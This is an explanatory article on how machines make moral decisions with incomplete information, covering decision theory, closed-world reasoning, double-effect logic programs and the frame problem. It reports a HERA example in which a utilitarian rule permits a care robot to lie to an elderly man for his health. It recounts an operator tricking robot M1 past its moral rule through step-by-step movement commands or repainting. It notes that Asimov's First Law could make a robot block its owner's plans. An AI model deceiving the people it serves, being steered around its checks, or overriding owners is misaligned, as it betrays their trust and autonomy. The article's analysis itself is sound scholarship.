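# Moral decision-making by machines under incomplete information about consequences

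## What can a machine fail to know when it makes a moral decision?

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and philosophy that studies how to build machines whose behaviour towards people is morally acceptable. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) identifies 49 papers that describe 48 such machines, some built and others only specified in enough detail to build. Philosophers mostly test moral principles on cases with complete information. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will certainly kill five people unless somebody diverts it, and then it will certainly kill one. A machine in a hospital or on a road seldom has such complete information. It may lack facts about the people in front of it, the effects of its actions may be uncertain, and its program may not represent some effects at all.

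In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguishes between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, usually as safety or security features. For example, a cash machine checks the customer's balance and pays out the right amount, though nothing in it represents honesty or theft. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to the situation at hand, even when those principles conflict. Moor also describes a weaker kind, machines that merely have moral effects, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and a stronger kind, full ethical agents with consciousness and free will, of which adult humans are the standard example.

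The scheme is loose. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent, so one can dispute whether an autopilot is an agent at all. Moor himself had allowed, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. The distinction is still useful for the problem of missing information because it shows who has to foresee the consequences. The designer of a cash machine works out in advance what can go wrong and builds in a response. An explicit agent does part of that work during use, with whatever information it has at the time.

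Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Moor points out that, applied thoroughly, the law might oblige a household robot to roam the world preventing harm, or to block its owner's plans because they carry some risk. In 2009 he wrote that the lack of common-sense knowledge was probably the most serious objection to robot ethics, since computers worked best in well-defined domains and poorly in open, unpredictable ones. Language models have since absorbed a great deal of common-sense knowledge, but how far this helps with moral decisions needs to be tested.

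### The parts of a decision

Decision theorists break a choice into actions, states, consequences and values. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) illustrates this with a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Her possible actions are to release a moth that may eat the cactus or to keep uprooting it by hand. The states are the ways the world might be that matter to her choice, in this case that the moth will eat the cactus or that it won't. An action and a state together determine a consequence, such as "cactus eradicated" or "cactus thriving, money wasted", and she values some consequences more than others.

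The same structure applies to a hospital robot that must choose a drug for Ben, a patient with an infection. It can give him penicillin, which works fast but is dangerous to anyone allergic to it, or a slower drug that is safe for everybody. The numbers in the table are invented and represent how good or bad each consequence is.

| | Ben is not allergic | Ben is allergic |
|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin | Quick cure (100) | Severe reaction (−900) |
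| Give the slower drug | Slow cure (80) | Slow cure (80) |

The table is based on a causal model, a formal description of which actions and events cause which consequences. In this model, penicillin causes a reaction if the patient is allergic and a quick cure if not. If the robot had the right table and knew which column was true, it would only have to compare two numbers. There are at least five ways it can lack this knowledge.

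### Five kinds of ignorance

The simplest thing a machine can fail to know is a fact. If a patient named Ben arrives unconscious and nobody has recorded whether he has any allergies, the machine doesn't know whether he is allergic. The question has a definite answer, and a call to his family doctor would probably settle it.

Suppose nobody answers the call, but the hospital's statistics show that 5% of patients like Ben are allergic to penicillin. The robot now faces outcome uncertainty, which means it knows the possible consequences of its action but not which will occur. Because each consequence has a probability, the robot can calculate the action's expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For penicillin that is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−900) = 50, so the slower drug is the better choice, with an expected utility of 80. At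 a 1% chance of allergy, penicillin would be better, with an expected utility of 90. The two drugs tie at 2%. Even if a phone call gave the robot a perfect record, some outcome uncertainty would remain, because a drug can fail to clear an infection in a patient with no allergy.

The 5% figure may not be available either. Perhaps one study of patients like Ben finds a rate of 0.5% and another finds 10%, with no good reason to prefer one or to split the difference. Uncertainty about outcomes is called ambiguity when no single set of probabilities can be justified. The idea goes back to the economist Frank Knight. According to Moscati and Zappia's summary in *Between Worlds* (2024), Knight classified a decision as made under "risk" if the decision-maker knows the probabilities of the relevant events, and under "uncertainty" if not. Many economists doubted that the difference showed up in people's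 behaviour. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, replied by describing situations in which many reasonable people choose deliberately, following a rule that can be stated, yet their choices fit no assignment of probabilities.

A common way to represent ambiguity is to replace the single probability with a set of them (Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill, *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024). Each probability gives its own expected utility. For Ben, penicillin's expected utility is 95 if the rate is 0.5% and 0 if it is 10%. The slower drug's 80 lies within that range, so comparing expected utilities no longer determines which drug is better.

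The cases so far assume that the decision table has the right rows and columns, but a decision-maker can also be unaware of a possibility or concept altogether, and so unable to give it a probability or a value. Steele and Stefánsson's conservationist never considers that the moth might itself become a pest and eat native plants. In another of their examples, the early industrialists could not have allowed for a global greenhouse effect, which was well beyond the science of their day. Steele and Stefánsson count somebody as aware of a possibility in a given decision if she could factor it in without gathering more evidence or reflecting further.

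The Stanford Encyclopedia entry separates three sources of unawareness, and each has a rough counterpart in the robot. First, the robot may lack a concept. If its vocabulary contains nothing like antibiotic resistance, the harm that heavy use of penicillin does to future patients cannot appear in any table it builds. Second, it may have the concepts but never have put them together. It may track the stock cupboard, for example, while nothing in its program connects Ben's dose with the fact that this is the last vial and the woman in the next bed will need it within the hour. Third, it may fail to bring a known possibility to mind at the moment of choice, as when its search does not retrieve a stored warning. Steele and Stefánsson think the line between missing concepts and absent-mindedness is far from sharp where decisions are concerned. That seems right for the patient, who suffers the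 same harm in each case, but the engineer needs a different repair for each, because better retrieval will not supply a missing concept.

The table can be missing rows as well as columns. For example, the robot may have no row for the option of phoning Ben's daughter. Philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for when a decision-maker comes to recognise a possibility it had not represented, and there are formal theories of how to reason before and after this happens.

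Finally, the robot may have every fact and still not know what it ought to do. Suppose Ben is awake, certainly not allergic, and refusing the injection, while a slower cure would leave him with lasting pain. Whether his refusal outweighs his recovery is a question about moral principle. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or principle is correct. It is easy to confuse with factual uncertainty, because missing facts can also make a moral rule hard to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry mentions a person who accepts that promises bind but lacks a fact she needs, because she cannot remember what she promised. Similarly, if the robot has lost the note of what Ben decided yesterday, a nurse may be able to supply the missing fact. But a nurse cannot look up how much weight Ben's refusal should have, and the procedures philosophers have proposed for such cases are also disputed.

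### Closed and open worlds

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter named the two standard answers to what a program should conclude from the missing allergy record. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement that the program cannot derive from its stored knowledge counts as false, while under the open-world assumption it is unknown.

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives good reasons for treating facts missing from a database as false. An airline's database lists its flights and the cities they connect, so if it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, one can sensibly conclude that the flight does not connect them. Reiter's other example is a school with four teachers and three students, whose database holds four facts about who teaches whom. Under ordinary logic, a query for who does not teach student B returns an empty answer, because no stored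 fact rules anybody out. To get the expected answer, somebody would have to enter the eight remaining pairs as explicit negatives. In real databases, negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, so it is natural to store only the positives and treat every gap as a "no". Reiter acknowledged that this convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented".

Suppose a hospital's database contains only one fact, that Ann is allergic to penicillin, and someone asks whether Ben is allergic too.

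| Patient | In the store | Closed-world answer | Open-world answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Allergic to penicillin | Allergic | Allergic |
| Ben | Nothing | Not allergic | Unknown |

Logic programs usually reach the closed-world answer through negation as failure. Clark's *Negation as Failure* (1978) states the rule that a program may infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Suppose the robot's rule is "give penicillin to a patient who has an infection and is not allergic". To check the second condition for Ben, the program searches for a proof that he is allergic. It finds a stored allergy fact only for Ann, and no rule that would imply Ben is allergic. Because the search fails, the program concludes that Ben is not allergic, and the robot gives the injection.

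Negation as failure and the closed-world assumption usually agree, but they can differ because negation as failure is a search procedure, and a search may never end. The closed-world assumption is simply that the store holds everything relevant. If the only rule about a statement P is the circular "P if P", then P cannot be derived, so the closed-world assumption makes it false, but a program using negation as failure loops forever without returning an answer.

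This kind of reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can remove an old conclusion. If someone adds "Ben is allergic" to the store, the program no longer derives that he is not. This is convenient in a flight database, but on a hospital ward it helps only if someone records the allergy before Ben gets the injection.

The textbook section *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption* describes an electrician's assistant program in which the user enters only the switches that are up, and the program assumes every other switch is down. This works because the user leaves out a switch only when it is down, never because they didn't check it. That condition fails in Ben's case, because a blank under "allergies" might mean that a nurse asked him and he had none, or that nobody asked. A program making the same assumption would conclude in both cases that he has no allergies.

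The closed-world assumption also leads to contradiction when the available information shows that one of two things is true but not which. Suppose a torn label shows that one of two other patients, Carl or Dora, is allergic. The program cannot prove that either one is allergic, so it counts both as not allergic, which contradicts the label. Reiter gave this example in abstract form. He also proved that the contradiction cannot arise in a store that contains only plain facts and if-then rules with a single positive conclusion. The engineer can therefore keep the system consistent by leaving the label out, but the program will still treat both patients as not allergic when one of them is.

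Open-world reasoning avoids these errors by correctly answering "unknown" to the question about Ben, but that answer does not settle which drug he gets. If the robot may give penicillin only when it can prove that the patient is not allergic, everyone with a blank record gets the slower drug until somebody fills in the record. The engineer could also reverse the default and count every patient as allergic until cleared. The choice of default depends on which mistake is worse, so whoever designs the store for a ward is already making a moral decision.

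A machine can also be uncertain within a closed world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the states in a decision problem are mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, so exactly one is true. Their probabilities must therefore add up to 1. When the robot gives "allergic" 5% and "not allergic" 95%, it is uncertain about Ben but leaves no probability for anything it hasn't listed, such as an effect on the woman in the next bed. More data of the same sort will shift probability between the two states but never add a third. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory underlies much of this work, recognized this limit. According to the blog Eight to Late (2015), he confined the theory to "small worlds", where one can "look before you leap" because it is feasible to list every contingency. In a "grand world", one has to deal with contingencies as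 they arise.

A machine that uses the open-world assumption can still be confined to a small world. It can answer "unknown" about Ben's allergy only because its store already has a name for Ben and a term for allergy. Reiter's own open-world examples use fixed lists, such as four people and two cities. In an open-world setting, which is harder to cope with, objects, effects or kinds of case can turn up that the machine's representation does not contain. A program can follow the open-world assumption fully and still be unable to represent the question about antibiotic resistance.

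### By what standard is the decision right?

Suppose the robot takes Ben's blank record to mean that he has no allergy, and gives him penicillin. He turns out not to be allergic and is well by the end of the week. Did the robot decide correctly?

In a case the philosopher Frank Jackson devised in 1991, a doctor named Jill must choose among three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on moral decision-making assigns illustrative values of 100 to the cure, 90 to partial relief and −100 to death. With even odds, B and C each have an expected utility of 0, and A has 90. If the choice is judged by actual results, Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure, but if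 it is judged by what she can know, she ought to prescribe A, even though A is the one drug certain not to be the best. The rule of doing whatever is most likely to turn out best fails here because it favors B or C, which each have a 50% chance of being the best drug, over A, which has none.

Philosophers distinguish three standards for what a decision-maker ought to do. The objective "ought" depends on the actual results, the subjective "ought" on what she believes, and the prospective "ought" on what her evidence supports. Some writers hold that only one of the three can be the real "ought", while others use several for different purposes.

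The difference between belief and evidence matters more for machines than it may seem to. If a robot's stored conclusions count as its beliefs, then a closed-world robot "believes" that Ben is not allergic, and by the subjective standard it was right to give him penicillin and would have been right even if the injection had killed him. The subjective standard therefore excuses every error that the robot's own assumptions produce. By the prospective standard, the robot made a bad decision that happened to turn out well, because a blank that might only mean nobody asked is poor evidence that Ben is not allergic.

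Unawareness also makes this standard hard to apply, because one can hardly fault a decision for ignoring a possibility that nobody could have had in mind. Steele and Stefánsson describe the choice between hydropower and imported coal in Iceland, where the first hydropower plant was built in 1904. Given what people now know about the climate, hydropower was arguably the right choice, but the people who chose it were unaware of one of the best reasons for it. A possibility missing from a robot's table may have been familiar to the designer who drew up the table, and then the fair question is what the designer could have foreseen.

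Actual results still matter because they are how hospitals discover bad rules, but they are slow and noisy evidence. The moth that Australia released against prickly pear in the 1920s wiped out the cactus, although other pest controls the country introduced ended badly. If 5% of patients with blank records are allergic, a robot that takes every blank to mean "no allergy" has about a 60% chance of treating ten of them without a reaction.

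## How do logic-based systems represent and resolve a moral dilemma?

The robot treating Ben needs only one rule, which states who may have penicillin. A system needs more than this to handle a moral dilemma, because every option harms somebody, and whether a harm is acceptable may depend on how it comes about. Logic-based systems represent a dilemma as a set of possible actions and a causal model that derives the consequences of each. They then test the actions against a moral principle written as a formula. Researchers have tried these systems mostly on thought experiments. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) points out that such cases involve few actions, few relevant factors and outcomes that are known with certainty.

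Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* describes two versions of the trolley problem that show what the systems have to capture. In the Bystander case, the standard version, Hank can throw a switch to divert the trolley from five people to one man on a parallel side track. In the Loop Track case, the side track loops back to the main line, and a heavy man is standing on the loop. If Ned throws the switch, the trolley will kill the man, but his body will slow it enough for the five to escape.

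In both cases, throwing the switch kills one person and saves five. Yet in research that Pereira and Saptawijaya cite, most people from a wide range of populations judged that Hank may throw the switch and Ned may not. These judgments fit the principle of double effect, which has roots in Catholic theology. It allows harm as a foreseen side effect of an act that serves a greater good, but forbids harm as an intended means to that good. Hank's action would save the five even if the man were not on the side track, while Ned's plan works only because the man is there.

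### Double effect as a test that a robot can run

HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, present. It represents a dilemma as a causal agency model with six parts:

- the actions
- the possible consequences
- an equation for each consequence, which makes it true or false depending on the other variables
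- a list of what the agent intends by each action
- a whole-number utility for each action and consequence
- the available options, each of which performs exactly one action

The equations may not run in a circle, so once the agent picks an action, every consequence has exactly one value.

For the Bystander case, Lindner and colleagues use two equations, which look like this with descriptive names in place of their symbols:

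```
OneDies := Throw
FiveDie := not Throw
```

One logic-based model of the trolley problem assigns a utility of −1 to the single death and −5 to the five deaths. Avoiding the single death has a utility of +1, and avoiding the five deaths has a utility of +5. The agent who throws the switch intends that the five don't die.

Their paper has no model of Loop Track, but its conventions are enough to build one. The utilities and the intention stay the same, and only the second equation changes:

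```
OneDies := Throw
FiveDie := not Throw, or not OneDies
```

In other words, the five die if the trolley goes straight on, or if it goes round the loop without hitting the man.

HERA identifies causes with a but-for test. X is a but-for cause of Y if both are true and Y would have been false had X been false. HERA tests this by setting X to false, ignoring X's own equation, and recalculating everything else. An action is permissible under double effect if it meets all five conditions below.

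| Condition | Bystander | Loop Track |
|---|---|---|
| The action is not bad in itself | Met: throwing a switch has utility 0 | Met: 0 |
| The agent intends nothing bad | Met: the intention is that the five live | Met |
| The agent intends something good | Met: +5 | Met: +5 |
| No bad consequence is a means to a good one | Met: without the one death, the five still live | Violated: without the one death, the five die |
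| The action's direct consequences add up to more than zero | Met: −1 + 5 = 4 | Met: −1 + 5 = 4 |
| Verdict | Permissible | Forbidden |

The fourth condition distinguishes the Bystander case from the Loop Track case. In the Bystander model, HERA sets "OneDies" to false while keeping the switch thrown. The fate of the five depends only on the switch, so they survive, and the man's death is a side effect. The same step in the Loop Track model makes "FiveDie" true, so his death is a but-for cause of their survival. Adding up utilities cannot distinguish the cases, because throwing the switch scores 4 and refraining scores −4 in both.

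HERA also includes a utilitarian principle, which permits the action with the highest total utility, and a Pareto principle, which permits any action unless another improves on it without making anything worse. Lindner and colleagues want a robot to have several principles so that it can pause and ask people when the principles give different answers.

### Small modelling choices change the verdict

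The Loop Track model above uses one variable for both the collision and the death. But the man's body slows the trolley, and it would do so even if he survived. Suppose the engineer adds a separate variable for the collision, makes the death depend on it, and assigns the −1 only to the death. If HERA now forces the death to be false, the trolley still hits the man and the five still live. His death is therefore no longer a means to anything. The collision is a means, but it has no negative utility. All five conditions hold, so Ned may throw the switch, although the events being modeled are the same.

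Engineers have met the same difficulty in practice. *Specifying Agent Ethics* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that ran a version of HERA's double-effect test and would not evacuate its residents from a fire in the dark. The model assigned a utility of −1 to the lights being on, because they use electricity, and +10 to people's safety. People needed the lights to get out, so the lights were a means to their safety, and the test forbade using a bad consequence as a means. The developers could not agree on a fix at first, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. That is sensible for a house, but the same change makes it permissible for Ned to throw the switch.

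Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, avoid the problem in Ned's case with a different test for "means". They remove the people and objects involved in the bad effect from the description and check whether the good effect still happens. Without the man there is no collision, so the five die and his death counts as a means, however finely the engineer divides the variables. They admit that their definition is imperfect. It becomes unintuitive when the two effects share an object, as when somebody hits a window with a bat and the window breaks, because the test removes the window as well as the bat.

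The but-for test also fails when a harm would have happened anyway. In another of HERA's examples, an overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can throw the biggest person into the sea to save the other three passengers. If they don't, he drowns with the rest. Because he would die either way, HERA does not count the throw as a cause of his death, and double effect permits it. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) acknowledges the general weakness with a case in which somebody shoots a person already dying of poison, and the shot is not a but-for cause of the death.

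Outcomes with more than one sufficient cause are common outside thought experiments. Sarmiento and colleagues imagine two factories on a lake, each discharging enough waste to cut off a village's drinking water. If both start production at the same time, neither is a but-for cause of the shortage, since the other would have been enough. The researchers instead use a test from legal theory that counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. By that test, both factories are causes. The researchers translate the test into a logic program and prove the translation correct.

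### Decisions as hypotheses

Pereira and Saptawijaya use prospective logic programming, in which a program works out the consequences of each decision it might make. Their system, ACORDA, treats each possible decision as a hypothesis it can assume, and a rule states when that hypothesis is available. For example, throwing the switch is an option only if there is a side track.

One version of Loop Track has two loops, one with a heavy man on it and the other with a heavy rock. The program has three hypotheses: watch, turn the trolley left towards the man, or turn it right towards the rock. From "watch" it derives that five people die. From "left" it derives that the trolley hits the man, he slows it, and the five survive through an intentional killing. From "right" it derives that nobody dies.

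One constraint then removes any decision for which the program can derive no ending, and another removes any decision that involves an intentional killing. These constraints rule out turning left, whatever its benefits. A preference rule keeps the remaining decision with the fewest deaths, so the program turns the trolley right. If the only loop has the man on it, the only remaining decision is to watch. In the Bystander case, both options pass the constraints, so the program applies the preference rule and chooses one death over five. Pereira and Saptawijaya ran six trolley cases, and the results agreed with the judgments most people make.

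They could also replace the moral principle with another. Many moral philosophers think that Ned may throw the switch after all. Frances Kamm defends this view with a principle of triple effect, which distinguishes acting in order to bring about a harm from acting because the harm will occur. To model Kamm's principle, Pereira and Saptawijaya redefined "intentional killing" to cover only killing a man whom the agent himself puts on the track. The program then permitted turning the trolley towards a man already standing on the loop, but not turning it onto an empty loop and pushing somebody into its path.

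The agreement with human judgments is weaker evidence than it looks, because the programmers wrote the distinction between intentional and unintentional deaths into the rules by hand. A rule in the Bystander program labels any death on the side track as unintentional, and a rule in the Loop Track program labels a death as intentional if a human being slows the trolley. HERA instead calculates whether a death is a means, although the answer depends on the choice of variables.

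The Bystander program's rules are also closely fitted to the case they were written for. Suppose the side track is empty, so that throwing the switch would save five people without killing anyone. The printed program has a rule that derives one death if a person is on the side track, but no rule that derives zero deaths if the track is empty. Its only rule for how throwing the switch ends requires a number of deaths, so the program cannot derive an ending for that option. Through negation as failure, it treats the ending as absent. The constraint then discards the option, and the program lets five people die. A programmer who noticed the problem could fix it with one line. The program also treats every consequence as certain, though a later extension adds probabilities.

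### A lie that turns out to be true

In HERA's and ACORDA's trolley models, the agent cannot be mistaken about the facts. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, October 2026) presents a framework in which it can. The framework uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes down facts, rules and choices, and a solver computes every consistent set of statements that the rules support. Each set, called an "answer set", represents one complete course of action in this framework.

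One example is a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939). During the Spanish Civil War, Falangist soldiers interrogate Pablo, an anarchist, about where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo thinks Ramon is at his family's house. He first answers "Madrid", which is false. When the soldiers press him, he says "the cemetery", which he also believes is false. But Ramon is there, and the soldiers find and kill him.

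The story echoes a dispute of the 1790s over whether one may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is. The French writer Benjamin Constant held that people owe the truth only to those with a right to it. Kant replied that the duty to be truthful has no exceptions, and that a liar is responsible for the harm that follows, because a speaker controls whether he is sincere but not whether what he says is true.

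The framework stores two sets of facts, Pablo's beliefs and the actual state of the world, and applies the same causal rules to each. If the soldiers believe Pablo's answer, they search the place he names. If Ramon is there, they kill him (−4). If he isn't, they harm Pablo for lying (−3), unless Pablo has escaped. Pablo gets a chance to escape only if they leave for Madrid. He thinks they would believe "Madrid", but they would not. The table shows the results. The paper gives the rules for every entry except the last, which follows from its list of reasons the soldiers harm Pablo.

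| Pablo's answer | According to his beliefs | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Family's house | Ramon dies (−4) | Ramon is not there, Pablo suffers (−3) |
| Cemetery | Ramon is not there, Pablo suffers (−3) | Ramon dies (−4) |
| Madrid, then escape | Nobody suffers (0) | The soldiers don't believe it, Pablo suffers (−3) |

Icard and colleagues evaluate Pablo's two lies under three moral theories, two of which come in two versions.

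| Theory | What it requires | "Madrid" | "Cemetery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontologism | Never lie, and never enable a killing | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Principialism 1 | Be honest, except to somebody who has forfeited the truth | Permitted | Permitted |
| Principialism 2 | Be honest, unless honesty would have worse consequences | Permitted | Permitted |
| Consequentialism 1 | Do what is best according to the agent's beliefs | Permitted, with the escape | Forbidden |
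| Consequentialism 2 | Do what is actually best | Permitted | Forbidden |

Deontologism condemns both lies because Pablo asserts what he doesn't believe. It would also condemn naming the family's house, because he expects it to get Ramon killed. Silence, which the program includes among his options, breaks neither duty as Icard and colleagues write them. Both forms of principialism permit the lies, but for different reasons. Under the first, the soldiers lose their right to the truth because they intend to kill. The second compares expected totals, and given Pablo's beliefs, both lies (0 and −3) are better than the truth (−4).

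The two forms of consequentialism correspond to the subjective and objective senses of "ought". Given what Pablo believes, "Madrid" followed by an escape is the only harmless plan, but given the facts, "the cemetery" is the worst thing he could have said. The framework does not capture the prospective "ought" because it represents what Pablo believes but not how good his evidence is.

In this framework, Pablo can therefore hold a false belief about a listed fact, such as where Ramon is hiding, but he cannot be unsure. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats anything missing from his beliefs as something he believes to be false. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot represent a speaker who believes neither a statement nor its opposite. If Pablo had no idea where Ramon was and made an honest guess, the program would classify the guess as a lie. The causal rules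 are certain and common knowledge, so Pablo also cannot be wrong about how the world works, including what the soldiers will do if they find Ramon.

### What a closed description provides

The most basic advantage of these restrictions is that they produce a definite answer. Every atom is either true or false and the causal rules contain no cycles, so a given set of beliefs and a given decision lead to exactly one set of consequences. Icard and colleagues' program can then return a verdict for every theory. With open-world reasoning, some consequences would remain unknown, and a rule such as "choose the highest total" would have no totals to compare.

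A closed description also lets people trace a verdict back to its grounds. In another of HERA's examples, a care robot tries to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. His false belief (−1) motivates him to exercise, and he becomes healthy (+5). The utilitarian principle permits the lie, but the principle of double effect forbids it, and HERA records which condition failed. IMMANUEL, the robot that Lindner and colleagues built to run the library, can therefore explain that the lie would use something bad as a means. Anyone who disagrees can see whether the dispute is about the principle, a number or an equation.

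Finally, other programs can check a closed system exhaustively. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that ranks its possible tasks by Asimov's laws, which put protecting humans first, obeying them second and protecting itself third. They used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to test every way two or three tasks could compare under the laws. They confirmed that the robot chose a task that broke the third law only when all the alternatives broke the first or second. This is much stronger evidence than passing a sample of tests. But Dennis and Fisher stress that it shows only that the program follows the laws, not that the laws match what the people concerned value. The check also covers only combinations of things that somebody has listed.

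### A new situation with an unlisted effect

Icard and colleagues claim that applying their framework to a new moral situation requires "adjusting parameters, not rules". They support this with two variations on the story, neither of which needed a new rule. In one, they add the fact that the soldiers would believe "Madrid", so the lie works and Pablo escapes. In the other, the questioner is a friend of Pablo's who has a private motive to kill Ramon, and they delete the facts that label the questioner a murderer. The first form of principialism now forbids the lie, because the friend has not forfeited the right to the truth, while the second still permits it, because honesty would do more harm.

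The friend is a good test of how the theories differ, but the Madrid variation is a weaker one. Icard and colleagues report that expected utility now singles out "Madrid", but it already did so in the original story. The added fact could not have affected expected utility, which depends on Pablo's beliefs, because they add it to the actual state of the world. It instead raises the actual result of saying "Madrid" from −3 to 0.

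Both variations use only predicates that the program already had. Apart from speech, its events are a search, a killing, a harm to somebody for one of four listed reasons, and an escape. Suppose Pablo knows that the soldiers burn down every house they search, and he assigns a value of −5 to a family losing its home. By his values, sending the soldiers to a house in Madrid should now score −5, and the cemetery, at −3, would be the better lie. But the program has no predicate for losing a home and no rule that derives it, so under the closed-world assumption the loss is false even if Pablo says otherwise. "Madrid" keeps its score of 0, and the program recommends it as harmless without indicating that a consequence is missing.

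An engineer could get the right answer without writing a rule by giving the search in Madrid a utility of −5, since the framework can assign a utility to any event. This works as long as the fire always follows the search. If the soldiers burn a house only when its residents resist, the program needs a predicate for resistance and a rule that connects it to the fire. Even then, Deontologism would not count the fire as harm, because its rule against causing harm covers only killing. In every case, a person has to know about the fires before encoding them.

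Much of the framework would stay the same in a new situation. The rules that classify a statement as a lie do not depend on what the soldiers burn, and the consequentialist rule adds up whatever events it receives. If "rules" means only these, the claim holds for many new situations, but it fails for the causal rules. Icard and colleagues come close to granting this. They mention G. E. Moore's view that knowledge is valuable in itself, so that a lie is bad partly because it leaves somebody with a false belief, and they write that modelling this would require representing such effects explicitly among the events. Their conclusion is also more modest than their opening claim, since it restricts the framework to cases whose consequences can be predicted with a causal model.

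Attempts to make HERA more flexible also keep the actions and their effects fixed. Lindner and colleagues let a robot hold several causal models at once, each with a probability. In their example, the robot doesn't know whether baking a cake is good or bad, or whether killing three people is. It starts with four models at 25% each, one for every combination of these values. All four contain the same actions and effects. After the robot sees somebody praise a cake and somebody condemn a killing, the probability of the model in which cakes are good and deaths are bad rises to 64%.

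Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), let a smart home adjust its model to its circumstances. At night, for instance, being able to see loses its value and waking the residents becomes a harm. Such an update can change the utilities, the goals, the known facts and who is affected by what, but it leaves the causal equations and the lists of actions and consequences unchanged.

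Sarmiento and colleagues give the example of an agent deciding whether to make a vaccine compulsory, which at first looks like a conflict between personal liberty and collective safety. The reasoning changes if a large part of the population is allergic to the vaccine, and changes again if most of the allergic people belong to one ethnic group. A program with predicates for liberty and safety, but none for allergy or ethnicity, would return the same verdict in all three cases.

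## What goes wrong when the stored facts and effects are incomplete?

A program with no predicate for allergy cannot work out that a vaccine will harm allergic people. A program that has all the right predicates can still miss a harm if no rule connects that harm to the action. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (Briggs, 2012) describes an imaginary robot, M1, with this fault. M1 is in a room with several towers of soda cans in different colours, and it knows who owns the cans of each colour. Its single moral rule forbids it to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to somebody who isn't there, and the operator owns the rest.

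The operator orders M1 to knock down the red tower, and it refuses. The operator then uses simple movement commands to steer it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and M1 drives through the tower. The moral rule is right, and the robot's stored facts include whose tower it is, but nothing in its program links going straight to a tower falling over, so the rule doesn't block the command. If M1 used negation as failure, it would even conclude that going straight knocks nothing down. Briggs deliberately made the ethics trivial so that any wrongdoing had to come from the information that reaches the moral rule.

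### The frame problem

Briggs points out that the obvious fix, a rule that going straight destroys a tower directly ahead, doesn't cover a red tower that stands behind another one or is hit when a neighbouring tower topples. If M1 can also move towers, throw things or repaint cans, the programmer needs many more rules. Since M1 judges ownership by colour, painting the red tower green might get round the ban.

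All of these are unlisted side effects, but a program can also lack a precondition. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a variant of the trolley problem in which a villain is pulling a lever to send a trolley towards some workers, and a bystander can stop her only by shooting her. The switch has rusted and won't move, so the shot injures her for nothing. A program without the precondition that the switch can move would treat the shot as necessary to save the workers, whereas M1's missing rule made a harmful action look harmless.

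Programmers often deal with preconditions by adding a general exception. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) uses the rule that if the driver presses the brake and nothing is abnormal, the car slows down. The program assumes nothing is abnormal until it has evidence that something is. If it is given the fact that there was a storm last night, it may infer from its stored facts about the local weather that there is ice on the road, and withdraw its prediction. This works only because the program already lists ice among the things that stop a car from slowing down. Without that entry, a program could have the ice among its stored facts and still predict that the car will slow down.

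Filling the gaps with very long lists would give the program too much to work through. The frame problem, in the broad sense that philosophers use, is the difficulty of working out which effects of an action matter without examining all of them. Briggs takes it from a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about three robots. The first, R1, pulls a wagon out of a room to rescue its spare battery and fails to realise that the bomb on the wagon will come too. The second, R1D1, deduces the implications of its actions and is still deducing irrelevant ones when the bomb goes off. The third, R2D1, can tell which implications are irrelevant, but it is too busy listing and ignoring them to act.

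M1 would soon be in the same position. It has four movement commands, so there are 4¹⁰, or just over a million, possible sequences of ten commands. A malicious operator needs to find only one whose result the robot predicts incorrectly. Briggs considers two shortcuts that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for military robots. One lets an operator override the robot's moral check by entering his credentials, so that others can later see who did it. That prevents paralysis, but in M1's case it gives the decision to the person who is trying to trick it. The other is a "guilt" counter, which goes up whenever the robot finds out that it has acted wrongly and makes the robot more cautious from then on. This works even if the robot doesn't know what went wrong, but it can't make the robot more cautious until at least one tower has fallen.

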